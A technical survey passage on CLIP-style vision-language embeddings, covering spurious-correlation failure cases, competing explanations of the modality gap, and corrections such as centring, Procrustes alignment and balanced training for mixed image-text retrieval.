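*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes the older datasets Waterbirds, CelebA and CounterAnimal in a test of methods for removing a concept from image embeddings. However, it uses only images with an artificially added feature to measure whether removal succeeded, because natural datasets lack pairs of the same picture with and without the concept.

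### Ambiguous words, printed text and visual correlations

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined the components of CLIP's image embeddings to find biases that nobody had thought to test for. They trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each embedding as a sum of at most 64 components from a set of 30,000. Many of these components correspond to something recognisable, such as clip art or a car logo.

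They then estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class prompt:

$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here a_j is the strength of component j in the image, and R_j is roughly how much the similarity would fall without that component. For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues recorded how much each component usually contributed to the similarity in images of that class. They then looked at images of other things that also scored highly for the class, and manually inspected any component that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual.

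This led to more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- 76 involved ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved text that appears in the image.
- 57 involved visual correlations between a class and a spurious attribute.

Dreyer and colleagues compared class prompts with linear classifiers trained on labelled image embeddings, measuring how often a real picture of the class scored higher than a misleading one. The class prompts did better on visual correlations but clearly worse on ambiguous words and text in images. One likely reason the prompts did better on visual correlations is that they are not fitted to ImageNet, so they don't pick up the correlations peculiar to it that a classifier trained on it can learn. With ambiguous words, a classifier learns from pictures whether "crane" means the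 bird or the machine, whereas the prompt contains only the word.

The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Dreyer and colleagues found the failures by looking for pictures that scored too highly with class prompts, which puts the prompts at a disadvantage. They also added 50 visual correlations that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, which may put the trained classifiers at a disadvantage.

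Other results confirm that linear classifiers can learn strong shortcuts. On CelebA, a linear classifier on ViT-L/14 embeddings had an average accuracy of 94.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 28.3%, compared with 72.8% for class prompts, according to figures that Chuang and colleagues took from earlier work. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP. It treated redness as a sign that skin was not melanoma. When they made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

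Better prompts helped with the language problems but made no measurable difference for visual correlations. Adding a fuller class description and phrases such as "an image of" raised the probability of ranking a real picture above a misleading one by about 15 percentage points for ambiguous words, 12 for text in images and 6 for compound nouns.

The large gain from species names on Waterbirds may not contradict this. The word "waterbird" contains the name of the misleading background, so some of the errors may come from the word and not from a learned link between a kind of bird and its habitat. Results from linear classifiers are consistent with this explanation. One trained on Waterbirds using ViT-L/14 embeddings reached 65.9% on the worst group, better than the prompts "waterbird" and "landbird" but worse than the species names.

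## Why image and text embeddings occupy separate regions

CLIP usually places a photograph of a dog closer to photographs of other things than to the sentence "a photo of a dog", because its image and text embeddings lie in two separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022) and found it in models trained on photographs, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Contrastive training is meant to bring matching images and texts together, so the gap is surprising, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

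### Measuring the gap

The gap vector g is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding, and the most common measure of the gap is its length, ‖g‖. Liang and colleagues measured a length of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The maximum is 2, because every embedding has length one. The length follows directly from the average similarities:

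$$\lVert g\rVert^2=s_{II}+s_{TT}-2s_{IT}$$

Here s_II is the average similarity between two images, s_TT between two texts, and s_IT between an image and a text. A gap of 0.82 therefore means that the similarity between two inputs of the same type is on average about 0.34 higher than between an image and a text.

A second measure is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, while 100% means that a flat boundary completely separates the two sets.

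Neither measure fully compares the two distributions. Suppose half the images lie at the north pole of a globe and half at the south pole, while the texts lie evenly around the equator. Both means are at the centre of the globe, so g is zero, even though no image is near any text. No flat boundary completely separates the images from the texts. The energy distance detects the difference because it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is twice the average distance between an image and a text, minus both the average distance between two images and the average distance between two texts.

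*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure, m/(m + w), where m is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and w is the average distance between two inputs of the same type. It measures how large the gap is relative to the space the embeddings take up, but not whether the image and text distributions are equal.

Schrodi and colleagues also found that two of CLIP's dimensions are enough to separate images from texts perfectly. In these dimensions, one modality varies a lot and the other hardly at all. Centring, which Li and colleagues use in their search method GR-CLIP, gives both modalities the same mean but leaves this difference in spread.

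### Narrow cones before training

Untrained networks give very similar embeddings to different inputs. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between embeddings from a randomly initialised ResNet, a common type of image network. They call this the cone effect, because all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

The effect comes from the non-linear steps between a network's layers. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs cannot point in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide random layer followed by ReLU is very likely to increase the similarity of two inputs, unless they are already nearly parallel. Over many layers, the embeddings contract into a narrow cone whose direction depends on the random weights. When Liang and colleagues randomly initialised the same network 25 times, the same data formed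 25 distinct cones. The embeddings from two encoders therefore start out apart even if the inputs are identical.

To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of CLIP from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary version, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. This reduced the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The cones therefore make the final gap larger, but a gap also forms without them.

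### Two encoders trained on the same images

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed several suspected causes of the separation at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders identical images. They also aligned the two sets of embeddings before training, so that the distance between their means was zero and a linear classifier scored 50% at telling them apart. After training on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero, the means were still only 0.06 apart, but the sets no longer overlapped and the classifier scored 100%. If the 0.06 is a squared distance, as in the paper's formula, the unsquared distance is about 0.24.

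Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to embeddings that occupy too little of the available space. When they trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 captioned photographs, the gap closed. When they fine-tuned CLIP with larger embeddings, the gap grew from 0.10 in 32 dimensions to 0.66 in 128. Adding loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together reduced the 128-dimensional gap to 0.08, although a classifier could still tell image embeddings from text embeddings 73% of the time.

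In July 2026, Mager and colleagues gave two small image encoders the same architecture and starting weights, so any image initially had the same embedding in both. Each training pair consisted of two altered versions of one handwritten digit, made by randomly rotating and cropping it, changing its brightness and adding noise. One encoder received the first version and the other the second, and training updated their weights separately. Mager and colleagues repeated this at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1.

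At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately. By the end of training, their means were 0.75 apart, almost as far as in CLIP, and a linear classifier identified which encoder had produced each embedding with 100% accuracy. At higher temperatures, the distance between the means fell steadily, reaching 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, and then changed little. Near that temperature, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply from 100% to about 50%.

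The two encoders received the same type of data and had the same architecture and starting weights, so a gap can form without differences in any of these. The remaining factors were separate weights for each encoder during training, a contrastive loss, a low temperature and random differences between the two versions of each digit.

### How separation can lower the loss

A simplified model by Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, helps explain the role of temperature. Every image has the value γ along one shared direction and every text has −γ. The rest of each embedding has length √(1 − γ²), because the total length must be one. If u_i and v_j are the directions of these remaining parts, then

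$$x_i\cdot t_j=(1-\gamma^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j-\gamma^2$$

The last term is the same for every image-text pair, so it cancels in the InfoNCE loss. The factor 1 − γ² remains and shrinks all differences between similarities. Widening the gap therefore has the same effect on the loss as raising the temperature from τ to τ/(1 − γ²). For a gap of 0.82, γ is about 0.41, so the effect is like raising the temperature from 0.010 to 0.012.

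Shrinking the differences between scores lowers the loss when the model ranks a mismatched pair above the matching one. Suppose an image scores 0.28 with its own caption and 0.30 with a competing one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this image is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. Halving the difference lowers the loss to 1.31, even though the ranking is still wrong. For an image whose own caption leads by 0.02, halving the difference raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31.

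The wrongly ranked image's loss falls by 0.81, and the correctly ranked image's loss rises by 0.19. In this example, halving every difference therefore lowers the average loss if more than about 19% of the images are ranked wrongly. At a temperature of 1, the threshold is almost 50%, so separation lowers the average loss much more often at low temperatures.

Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in CLIP itself. They moved the image and text embeddings towards each other in small steps, rescaled them to length one, and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap became more favourable. They reproduced the effect with six simulated image-text pairs on a sphere. Two of the pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other's caption than to its own. Without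 the mismatch, the gap no longer had an advantage.

Mager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by letting the temperature τ approach zero. The loss for a wrongly ranked image is then roughly the difference between its similarity to the best competing caption and its similarity to the correct one, divided by τ. If the model can't correct the ranking, it can still lower the loss by making all the similarities more alike.

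However, this does not explain why the two sets move to different regions. If images and texts were both at +γ along the shared direction, the differences would shrink by the same factor, but there would be no gap. Packing the embeddings more tightly lowers the InfoNCE loss in this situation, but whether the two sets share a region does not affect it.

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain why the gap persists when encoders start in separate cones. They show that training first flattens each set along the direction of the gap by pushing back the embeddings nearest the other set and pulling in those furthest away. Once all images share one value along this direction and all texts share another, the forces along it cancel. The cancellation requires each embedding to receive a total matching probability of one from the other set, which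 was approximately true late in their simulations. Training then aligns images and texts in the other directions and leaves the gap in place. This explanation cannot account for the digit experiment, where the encoders started with no gap.

### Why training does not close the gap later

Almost all pairs are mismatched at the start of training, so the calculation above suggests that the gap should grow at first. Yaras and colleagues proved this for randomly placed embeddings in their simplified model. They also initialised CLIP 100 times, and each time the gap widened during the first ten training steps, by about 0.15 on average.

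As the model learns to match the pairs, sharper differences between the scores of matching and mismatched pairs start to lower the loss. Either closing the gap or lowering the learned temperature sharpens these differences, but the temperature falls much faster than the gap closes. Yaras and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the gap after t steps can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/(log t)². At that rate, a gap that shrank to a quarter of its size between step 100 and step 10,000 would take until about step 100 million to shrink to a quarter again. When they trained CLIP on 2,048 pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap followed this curve closely.

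Preventing the temperature from falling should therefore reduce the gap. When Yaras and colleagues trained models from scratch on COCO, the gap was 0.294 with a learned temperature, 0.122 with the temperature fixed at 0.04, and 0.019 with it fixed at 0.10. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, in which a temperature of 1 closed CLIP's gap, but notes that higher training temperatures reduce performance on other tasks.

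### Captions with less information than images

A photograph may show a red bicycle, a wet street and three people, while its caption mentions only the bicycle. The image alone does not determine which of these details the caption will include, so the image encoder cannot match the caption's embedding exactly. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this information imbalance is the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings.

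They tested this with synthetic images of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the images the same and changed how many of these properties the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions listed more properties, and with complete captions, training closed a gap that had been large at the start. They then trained three CLIP models on 12 million web images, one with full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The gap was larger with shorter captions.

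In another experiment, Schrodi and colleagues took the model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on the quarter-length ones. The gap grew much more with a frozen temperature than with an adjustable one, although the two versions' predictions ended up about equally uncertain. This fits the simplified model well. Shorter captions make more errors unavoidable, and training can reduce the resulting loss by raising the temperature or widening the gap.

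Chowers and colleagues object that information imbalance produces no gap in a minimal example with two images and one shared caption, where the loss is lowest when all three embeddings are identical. This is weak evidence against Schrodi and colleagues' explanation, because the example has no other caption to confuse with the right one. The experiments with two image encoders are a stronger objection, because a gap formed even though neither encoder consistently received less information than the other.

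### A theory of whole distributions

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (October 2025), Yi, Douady and Chen analyse which arrangement of embeddings minimises the loss when the number of pairs is unlimited. They measure the gap as the angle between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. If nothing restricts the embeddings, the loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the whole sphere, so there is no gap. If each modality must stay in a cone of fixed width, the loss is lowest when both cones have the same centre, which also leaves no gap.

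The result changes if each modality is confined to a different flat slice of the space. Researchers use the term "dimension collapse" for this loss of dimensions. The gap then shrinks only to the smallest angle the slices can form. On a globe, for example, the images might lie on the equator and the texts on a circle tilted by at least 20 degrees. In the best arrangement the theorem allows, the two means are 20 degrees apart.

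Yi and colleagues conclude that dimension collapse is the true cause of the gap between image and text embeddings. They show that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different, partly overlapping, lower-dimensional slices of the embedding space. But their theorem assumes a minimum angle between the slices and excludes centres that lie where the slices cross. It therefore explains why a gap remains after the collapse, but not why two encoders would collapse into different slices.

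Chowers and colleagues reject dimension collapse as an explanation for the gap between image and text embeddings. In one simulation, both sets of embeddings started as tight clusters with equal variance in every direction, and a gap remained after training. In another, both started completely flattened, and the gap closed.

The two teams partly answer different questions. Yi and colleagues describe the arrangement with the lowest possible loss, while Chowers and colleagues follow the path that training takes. In the latter's simulations, training can stop at an arrangement with a gap because its loss is already almost zero. Chowers and colleagues also show that training flattens each set of embeddings along the direction of the gap, so some of the collapse that Yi and colleagues observe in CLIP could be a result of the separation rather than its cause.

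### Mixing same-modality pairs into the loss

Ordinary InfoNCE compares a matched image-text pair only with mismatched image-text pairs, never with pairs of two images or two texts. Mager and colleagues' alternative, xNCE, adds these comparisons by swapping the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch before calculating the loss. Yaras and colleagues had already used a similar swap to reduce the gap between image and text embeddings.

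Each correct match is still between an image and its own caption, but some mismatched comparisons are now between two images or two texts. These make up about half of the mismatched comparisons if half the pairs are swapped, and about 2% if 1% are swapped. With a gap like CLIP's, they would score about 0.34 higher than otherwise equivalent image-text comparisons. The gap no longer cancels out in the loss, and keeping it makes the loss much higher.

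For the digit encoders at a temperature of 0.01, xNCE reduced the distance between the means from 0.75 to 0.09. A linear classifier could still separate the encoders' embeddings almost perfectly, so xNCE had mostly aligned the means without making the distributions the same. Digit recognition accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several versions of the loss. The table includes their test of the extra loss terms that Fahim and colleagues proposed. Retrieval accuracy is the percentage of searches in which the model ranked the right match first.

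| Loss | Distance between means | Modality classifier | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| InfoNCE with extra terms | 0.12 | 80.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 75.5% | 54.0% |
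| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 75.4% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of the pairs removed most of the gap between image and text embeddings without measurably affecting retrieval, and it improved zero-shot accuracy on all four image datasets tested. Swapping half the pairs brought the two distributions even closer but lost most of that improvement, and accuracy on ImageNet was lower than with ordinary InfoNCE. A smaller gap is therefore not always better, and shifting a trained model's embeddings can also reduce accuracy.

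The improvement is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to have damaged CLIP's general abilities. Yi and colleagues measured 63.3% on ImageNet for a CLIP model of similar size that had not been fine-tuned, compared with 54.0% for the best fine-tuned model here. Mager and colleagues have not yet trained an image-text model with xNCE from scratch, so it is unknown how well such a model would do.

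### Which causes are sufficient

The digit experiment is the best evidence that training two separate encoders with InfoNCE at a low temperature can be enough to create a large gap, even if the encoders start out identical and receive the same kind of data. The contrastive loss alone is not enough, because the gap largely disappeared at higher temperatures and closed in three dimensions.

Initial cones, mismatched pairs and incomplete captions each seem to partly explain the gap between image and text embeddings. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, removing the initial separation reduced the final gap by 43%. Mismatched pairs make separation more favourable, and incomplete captions probably contribute by making some mismatches unavoidable.

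Schrodi and colleagues found that complete captions close the gap, which seems to contradict Fahim and colleagues' view that the gap is inherent to contrastive training with two encoders. Much of this disagreement may come from how they measure the gap. When Fahim and colleagues gave both encoders identical images, the two encoders' mean embeddings were also close together, but a classifier revealed the separation. Schrodi and colleagues relied on distances and a two-dimensional plot, which could miss a separation that small.

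Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is a defect. Schrodi and colleagues see it as useful, because it lets a model adjust its uncertainty for individual inputs, while the temperature affects all inputs equally. Chowers and colleagues call it a bug, because it makes predictions more sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's consequences depend on the task. How much each cause contributes to the gap in the original CLIP is still unclear, because the training experiments used at most 12 million pairs, while CLIP used 400 million.

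## How modality bias distorts search, and what centring repairs

A person searching a news archive may want a photograph, an article or a captioned picture, whichever best fits the query. Mixed-modality search ranks all three in one list. The modality gap causes serious errors in this task, even with models that search image-only collections well.

### Why the gap matters only in a mixed list

Modality bias distorts rankings that mix images and texts, but cancels out when all the candidates are images. Suppose a text query has an average score of 0.20 with images and 0.50 with texts. A relevant image that scores 0.10 above the image average gets 0.30, while an irrelevant text that scores 0.05 below the text average gets 0.45 and ranks higher.

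Li and colleagues give the example of the query "A woman in a room with a cat". CLIP's top result was a description of a kitchen with no woman or cat in it, and a description of a hot dog came third. The correct document, a photograph with a description, was not in the top five.

Researchers usually measure search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results are ranked by relevance. If a query has only one relevant document and it appears at rank r in the first ten, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1). This is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The score is 0 if the document ranks lower.

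*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* directly tests the gap's effect on CLIP and SigLIP. The relevant item always had the opposite modality to the query, and it almost never ranked in the first ten, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.0002. Removing the direction along which the embeddings vary most, which nearly coincides with the gap vector g, raised the score to 0.216. Removing the direction with the second most variation gave only 0.0013, and removing random directions had no visible effect. The test is a worst case, because a real collection would usually have some relevant items of the same modality as the query, but it links the sorting by modality to one direction.

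### Replacing texts with screenshots

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether modality alone could change search results. They replaced a random share of the documents in two collections of scientific and medical texts with screenshots of the same text. Because the words were unchanged, a model unaffected by modality should have performed equally well whatever the share of screenshots.

CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 when the collection had only texts, fell to 0.02 with 99% screenshots, and rose to 0.36 with only screenshots. The score was lowest at 99% screenshots because a few texts are enough to fill the top of the list. One of the collections has 3,633 documents, so about 36 texts remain when 99% are screenshots. CLIP probably scored higher with only screenshots than with only texts because its training compares texts with images but never with other texts.

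Li and colleagues then simulated the bias by giving every screenshot a score of zero, which put it below the texts. The simulated curve closely matched the real one. This shows that ranking screenshots lower is enough to produce the drop, but not that the gap causes the lower ranking. Their correction is better evidence that it does, because removing the difference between the means largely flattens the curve. They found similar curves, and a similar improvement, when they replaced captions with photographs and when they tested models for video and audio.

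### Centring with GR-CLIP

The correction, GR-CLIP (for "gap-removed"), leaves the model unchanged and works on its embeddings:

1. Embed about 10,000 sample queries, 10,000 texts and 10,000 images, and calculate the mean of each set.
2. Subtract the query mean from each query, the text mean from each text document and the image mean from each image.
3. For a document with both an image and a text, take a weighted average of the two centred embeddings.
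4. Rescale every embedding to length one and rank the documents by their dot product with the query.

The document embeddings need correcting only once, so centring adds negligible computation to each search. Queries have their own mean because they are usually shorter than text documents and often phrased as questions. Li and colleagues calculated a separate query mean for one dataset with especially short queries. The means therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the modality, so a reference set should resemble the collection that people will search.

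Centring also helps with documents that contain both images and text. Li and colleagues found that averaging the uncorrected image and text embeddings usually did no better than using the stronger of the two alone. After centring, a mixture did better than either.

Centring can slightly change the results of an ordinary image search too, although the gap does no harm there. Subtracting the image mean from every image would not change their order. Subtracting the query mean μ_Q from the query does, because

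$$(q-\mu_Q)\cdot x=q\cdot x-\mu_Q\cdot x$$

and the last term lowers the scores of images that are close to queries in general. Rescaling also affects each image differently. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, centring lowered recall in ordinary search by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Projecting out the single gap direction, without rescaling, cost 0.071. *TowerBridge* (2026) found that the benefit of such shifts depends on the direction of the search, so closing the gap does not reliably improve both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. Going further and removing the strongest remaining directions after centring lowered retrieval scores for every model in that comparison.

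### Results on MixBench

Li and colleagues built MixBench to test search over a realistic mixture of images, texts and documents that contain both. Its four parts come from Google WIT (Wikipedia images and texts), MSCOCO (everyday photographs), OVEN (questions about pictured objects) and VisualNews. Each part has about 1,000 queries and equal numbers of the three types of item.

They compared GR-CLIP with VLM2Vec, an embedding model built on a large vision-language model. VLM2Vec processes images and text in a single network, whereas CLIP has a separate encoder for each. The table shows NDCG@10 averaged over the four parts.

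| Model | Uncorrected | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| VLM2Vec, based on LLaVA-NeXT | 0.62 | – |
| VLM2Vec, based on Qwen | 0.63 | – |

SigLIP gained the most, 26 points, and finished four points ahead of VLM2Vec. OpenAI's CLIP gained 15 points and only matched VLM2Vec, but that is still a good result because VLM2Vec needs about 75 times as much computation. VLM2Vec did better on the MSCOCO part, but it had been trained on MSCOCO.

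Li and colleagues calculated their means from the training portions of datasets that MixBench also uses. This avoids leaking test data, but the reference set matches the test data unusually well. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* reports a similar gain on the MSCOCO part, from 0.45 to 0.69, also using means from closely matched data. Filtering the results by content type instead gave 0.30, which is lower than with no correction.

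### Procrustes alignment

Centring gives the image and caption embeddings the same mean but does not rotate them. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example where this matters. Two images lie at (1, −ε) and (1, ε), and their captions at (−ε, 1) and (ε, 1), for some small ε. After centring, the images differ only vertically and the captions only horizontally, so every image is at right angles to every caption. Swapping the images' two coordinates would match each image exactly to its caption.

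Procrustes alignment finds the best such transformation from examples of matching images and texts. It looks for a matrix Q that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Qx_i-t_i\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q=I$$

Q can only rotate or reflect the image embeddings, so the similarities between them don't change. Finding Q requires no iterative training. If the columns of X are the image embeddings and those of T are the matching text embeddings, the singular value decomposition TXᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives Q = UVᵀ.

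A rotation can align the two sets well only if they have similar shapes. Maystre and colleagues prove an upper bound on the alignment error. If the similarity between two images differs from the similarity between their captions by δ (root mean square), the average squared distance between matched pairs after alignment is at most √(2D) δ, where D is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.96, which guarantees very little because two embeddings at right angles have a squared distance of 2. But this is a worst-case bound, and the actual errors were far below it when Maystre and colleagues aligned pairs of text models.

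On MixBench, they tested three versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP. Alignment alone did better than no correction, and alignment followed by centring did better than centring alone for nearly all models. The methods ranked in much the same order however they weighted the image and the text in combined documents. But alignment needs matched pairs, while centring needs only separate samples of images and texts. In their experiments with text models, the benefit of adding pairs levelled off at about 10,000.

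### A re-test on charts, slides and scanned pages

In October 2026, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, tested centring on visual documents, which are images that contain a lot of information in writing or diagrams. They used six datasets of charts, slides, infographics and other documents, with questions as queries. For the mixed collection, they kept some documents as images, replaced others with detailed descriptions written by a vision-language model, and paired the rest with a short summary. They report NDCG@10 multiplied by 100, averaged over the six datasets:

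| Model | Images only | Mixed | Mixed, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 40.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | – |

Centring nearly quadrupled CLIP's score on the mixed collection and left its score on images almost unchanged, at 47.9. However, SigLIP2 still did badly after centring, even though its predecessor had gained the most on MixBench.

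The difference between 36.0 and 48.1 overstates the bias that remains in CLIP, because the mixed test also merges all six datasets into one larger collection, which is harder to search. When Sun and colleagues varied the proportions of modalities within a single dataset and kept its size fixed, scores still dropped at intermediate proportions, and centring made the drop smaller without removing it. *MultiHaystack* (2026), a benchmark of images, videos and documents, also compared collections of equal size and found lower scores for those that mixed modalities.

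### A preference for text

Sun and colleagues argue that the remaining errors come from a preference for text. In one test, they added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a collection of images, and in another they added the same number of irrelevant pictures. The passages lowered the scores much more than the pictures did. Centring reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

They also compared text and image versions of the same slides. Relevant texts generally scored higher than relevant images, but this alone doesn't prove a bias, since a description may state what the model would otherwise have to read from a chart. A better measure is how often an irrelevant text outscores the relevant document. For UniME, a recent embedding model based on a vision-language model, this happened for 52.6% of queries when the relevant document was an image and 18.8% when it was a text. For a recent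 Jina model, the figures were 53.2% and 12.8%.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored 83.5 when all the documents were images, so it can evidently read them, and poor reading of images can't be the whole explanation for the bias. Modality preferences also vary widely between models. On a mixed collection tested in *MiMIC* (2026), the embedding model VISTA's recall in the first 20 results was 82.9% for relevant texts and 5.1% for relevant images. MiMIC's own model reached 80.2% for texts and 59.4% for images.

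Centring probably falls short partly because it equalises only the means. Suppose images and texts both have an average score of zero for a query, but the texts' scores vary more, so that one irrelevant text in a hundred scores above 0.30. A relevant image with a score of 0.25 may outscore every other image, but in a collection with 1,000 texts it will rank below at least ten of them. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* found that the image and text distributions still differed after centring in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

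Sun and colleagues go further and say that the preference for text, not the modality gap, spoils the ranking. Their evidence doesn't separate the two, because all their queries were texts. A model that ranks items higher when they share the query's modality would give the same results, and CLIP and SigLIP probably do this. Half the tests in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* used images as queries, and the average score could not have been as low as 0.0002 unless images also crowded out relevant texts.

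Models built on vision-language models may have a real bias towards text. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found that text-specific concepts dominate their representations, while CLIP and SigLIP2 are more evenly balanced. These models also have a modality gap. When *UniversalRAG* (2025) plotted the embeddings of six recent encoders, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding, texts formed a separate cluster. *UniversalRAG* avoids mixed lists by predicting which modality a query needs and searching only that collection. This sidesteps the bias, but a wrong prediction means searching the wrong collection.

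### Training with Trident

Sun and colleagues' own solution, Trident, retrains the embedding model. The idea of balancing modalities during training is older. *Universal Vision-Language Dense Retrieval* (2022) reported that models became biased when most of the wrong answers they trained on came from one modality. Queries moved towards the images when the difficult wrong answers were all texts, and towards the texts when they were all images.

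Trident balances the correct answers. Each training query has three of them: an image, a detailed description of it, and the image with a short summary. All three compete with each other and with the wrong answers for a total probability of one. If p_m is the probability of correct answer m, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\log p_m$$

Training on each modality separately would not have the same effect, because adding a constant to all the text scores would then leave every probability unchanged. Here, adding that constant would take probability away from the images.

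Suppose the three correct answers together have a probability of 0.9. If the text has 0.80 and the other two have 0.05 each, the loss is 2.07. If each has 0.30, the loss is 1.20. Sun and colleagues show that the loss splits exactly into a part that depends on the total and a part that penalises an uneven split:

$$L=-\log\rho+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,r)+\log 3$$

Here ρ is the total probability of the correct answers, r is how that total is divided among them, u is an equal three-way split, and D_KL measures how far r is from u. Training raises the score of a correct answer if its probability is below one third and lowers the score if its probability is above one third.

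Trident, trained on about 41,000 examples, raised Jina-CLIP-v2's score on the mixed documents from 42.7 to 55.5, compared with 47.8 for centring. A version based on the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached 73.9, while the much larger Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored 47.2. Irrelevant texts outscored the relevant document for 11.8% of queries when that document was an image and 10.4% when it was a text, so the preference for texts had almost disappeared.

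Most of the improvement came from the balanced training data. Trained on the same data without the shared loss, the Jina model reached 55.1 and the Qwen model 66.4. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since the same vision-language model wrote the training and test descriptions.

MixBench is a partial check on this because its texts come from other sources. Sun and colleagues trained new versions on 170,000 examples from the training sets of MMEB, a benchmark for embedding models, and searched all four parts of MixBench as one collection. The test is not fully independent of the training, because MMEB and MixBench both draw on MSCOCO and VisualNews. Centring raised CLIP ViT-L/14 from 38.0 to 60.6 and Jina-CLIP-v2 from 56.4 to 64.1, and Trident raised the Jina model to 70.5. The Qwen version of Trident scored 76.8, only three points more than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B without correction.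 For the newer models, mixing modalities therefore seems to be a much smaller problem with ordinary photographs than with charts and documents.

Sun and colleagues also tried forcing the three correct answers to have equal similarities to the query. This made the similarities slightly more even but lowered the final search score a little. A photograph and its description do not contain exactly the same information, so their best similarities to the query need not be equal.

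## Why closing the modality gap can reduce classification accuracy

Closing the modality gap can change the predicted labels in zero-shot classification, because moving every class prompt by the same amount raises some class scores more than others. In mixed search, the gap also pushes one kind of candidate below another, but that cannot happen here because every candidate is a text.

### Linear correction and the class scores

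The simplest way to close the gap is linear correction, which Liang and colleagues used when they first described the gap. It moves all images and all texts towards each other along the gap vector g:

$$x\to x-\alpha g,\qquad t_c\to t_c+\alpha g$$

The distance between the two means shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2α, so α = 0.5 closes the gap and a negative α widens it. The new score of class c is

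$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For any one image, the second and fourth terms on the right are the same for every class, so the only new term that can change the predicted label is −α g·t_c.

Suppose the true class scores 0.30 and a rival class scores 0.28, with g·t_c equal to −0.40 for the true class and −0.50 for the rival. These values are negative because g points from the texts towards the images. At α = 0.5, the true class gains 0.20 and the rival gains 0.25, so the rival scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.50, leaving out the terms common to both. The rival takes the lead once α exceeds 0.2, when 60% of the gap still remains.

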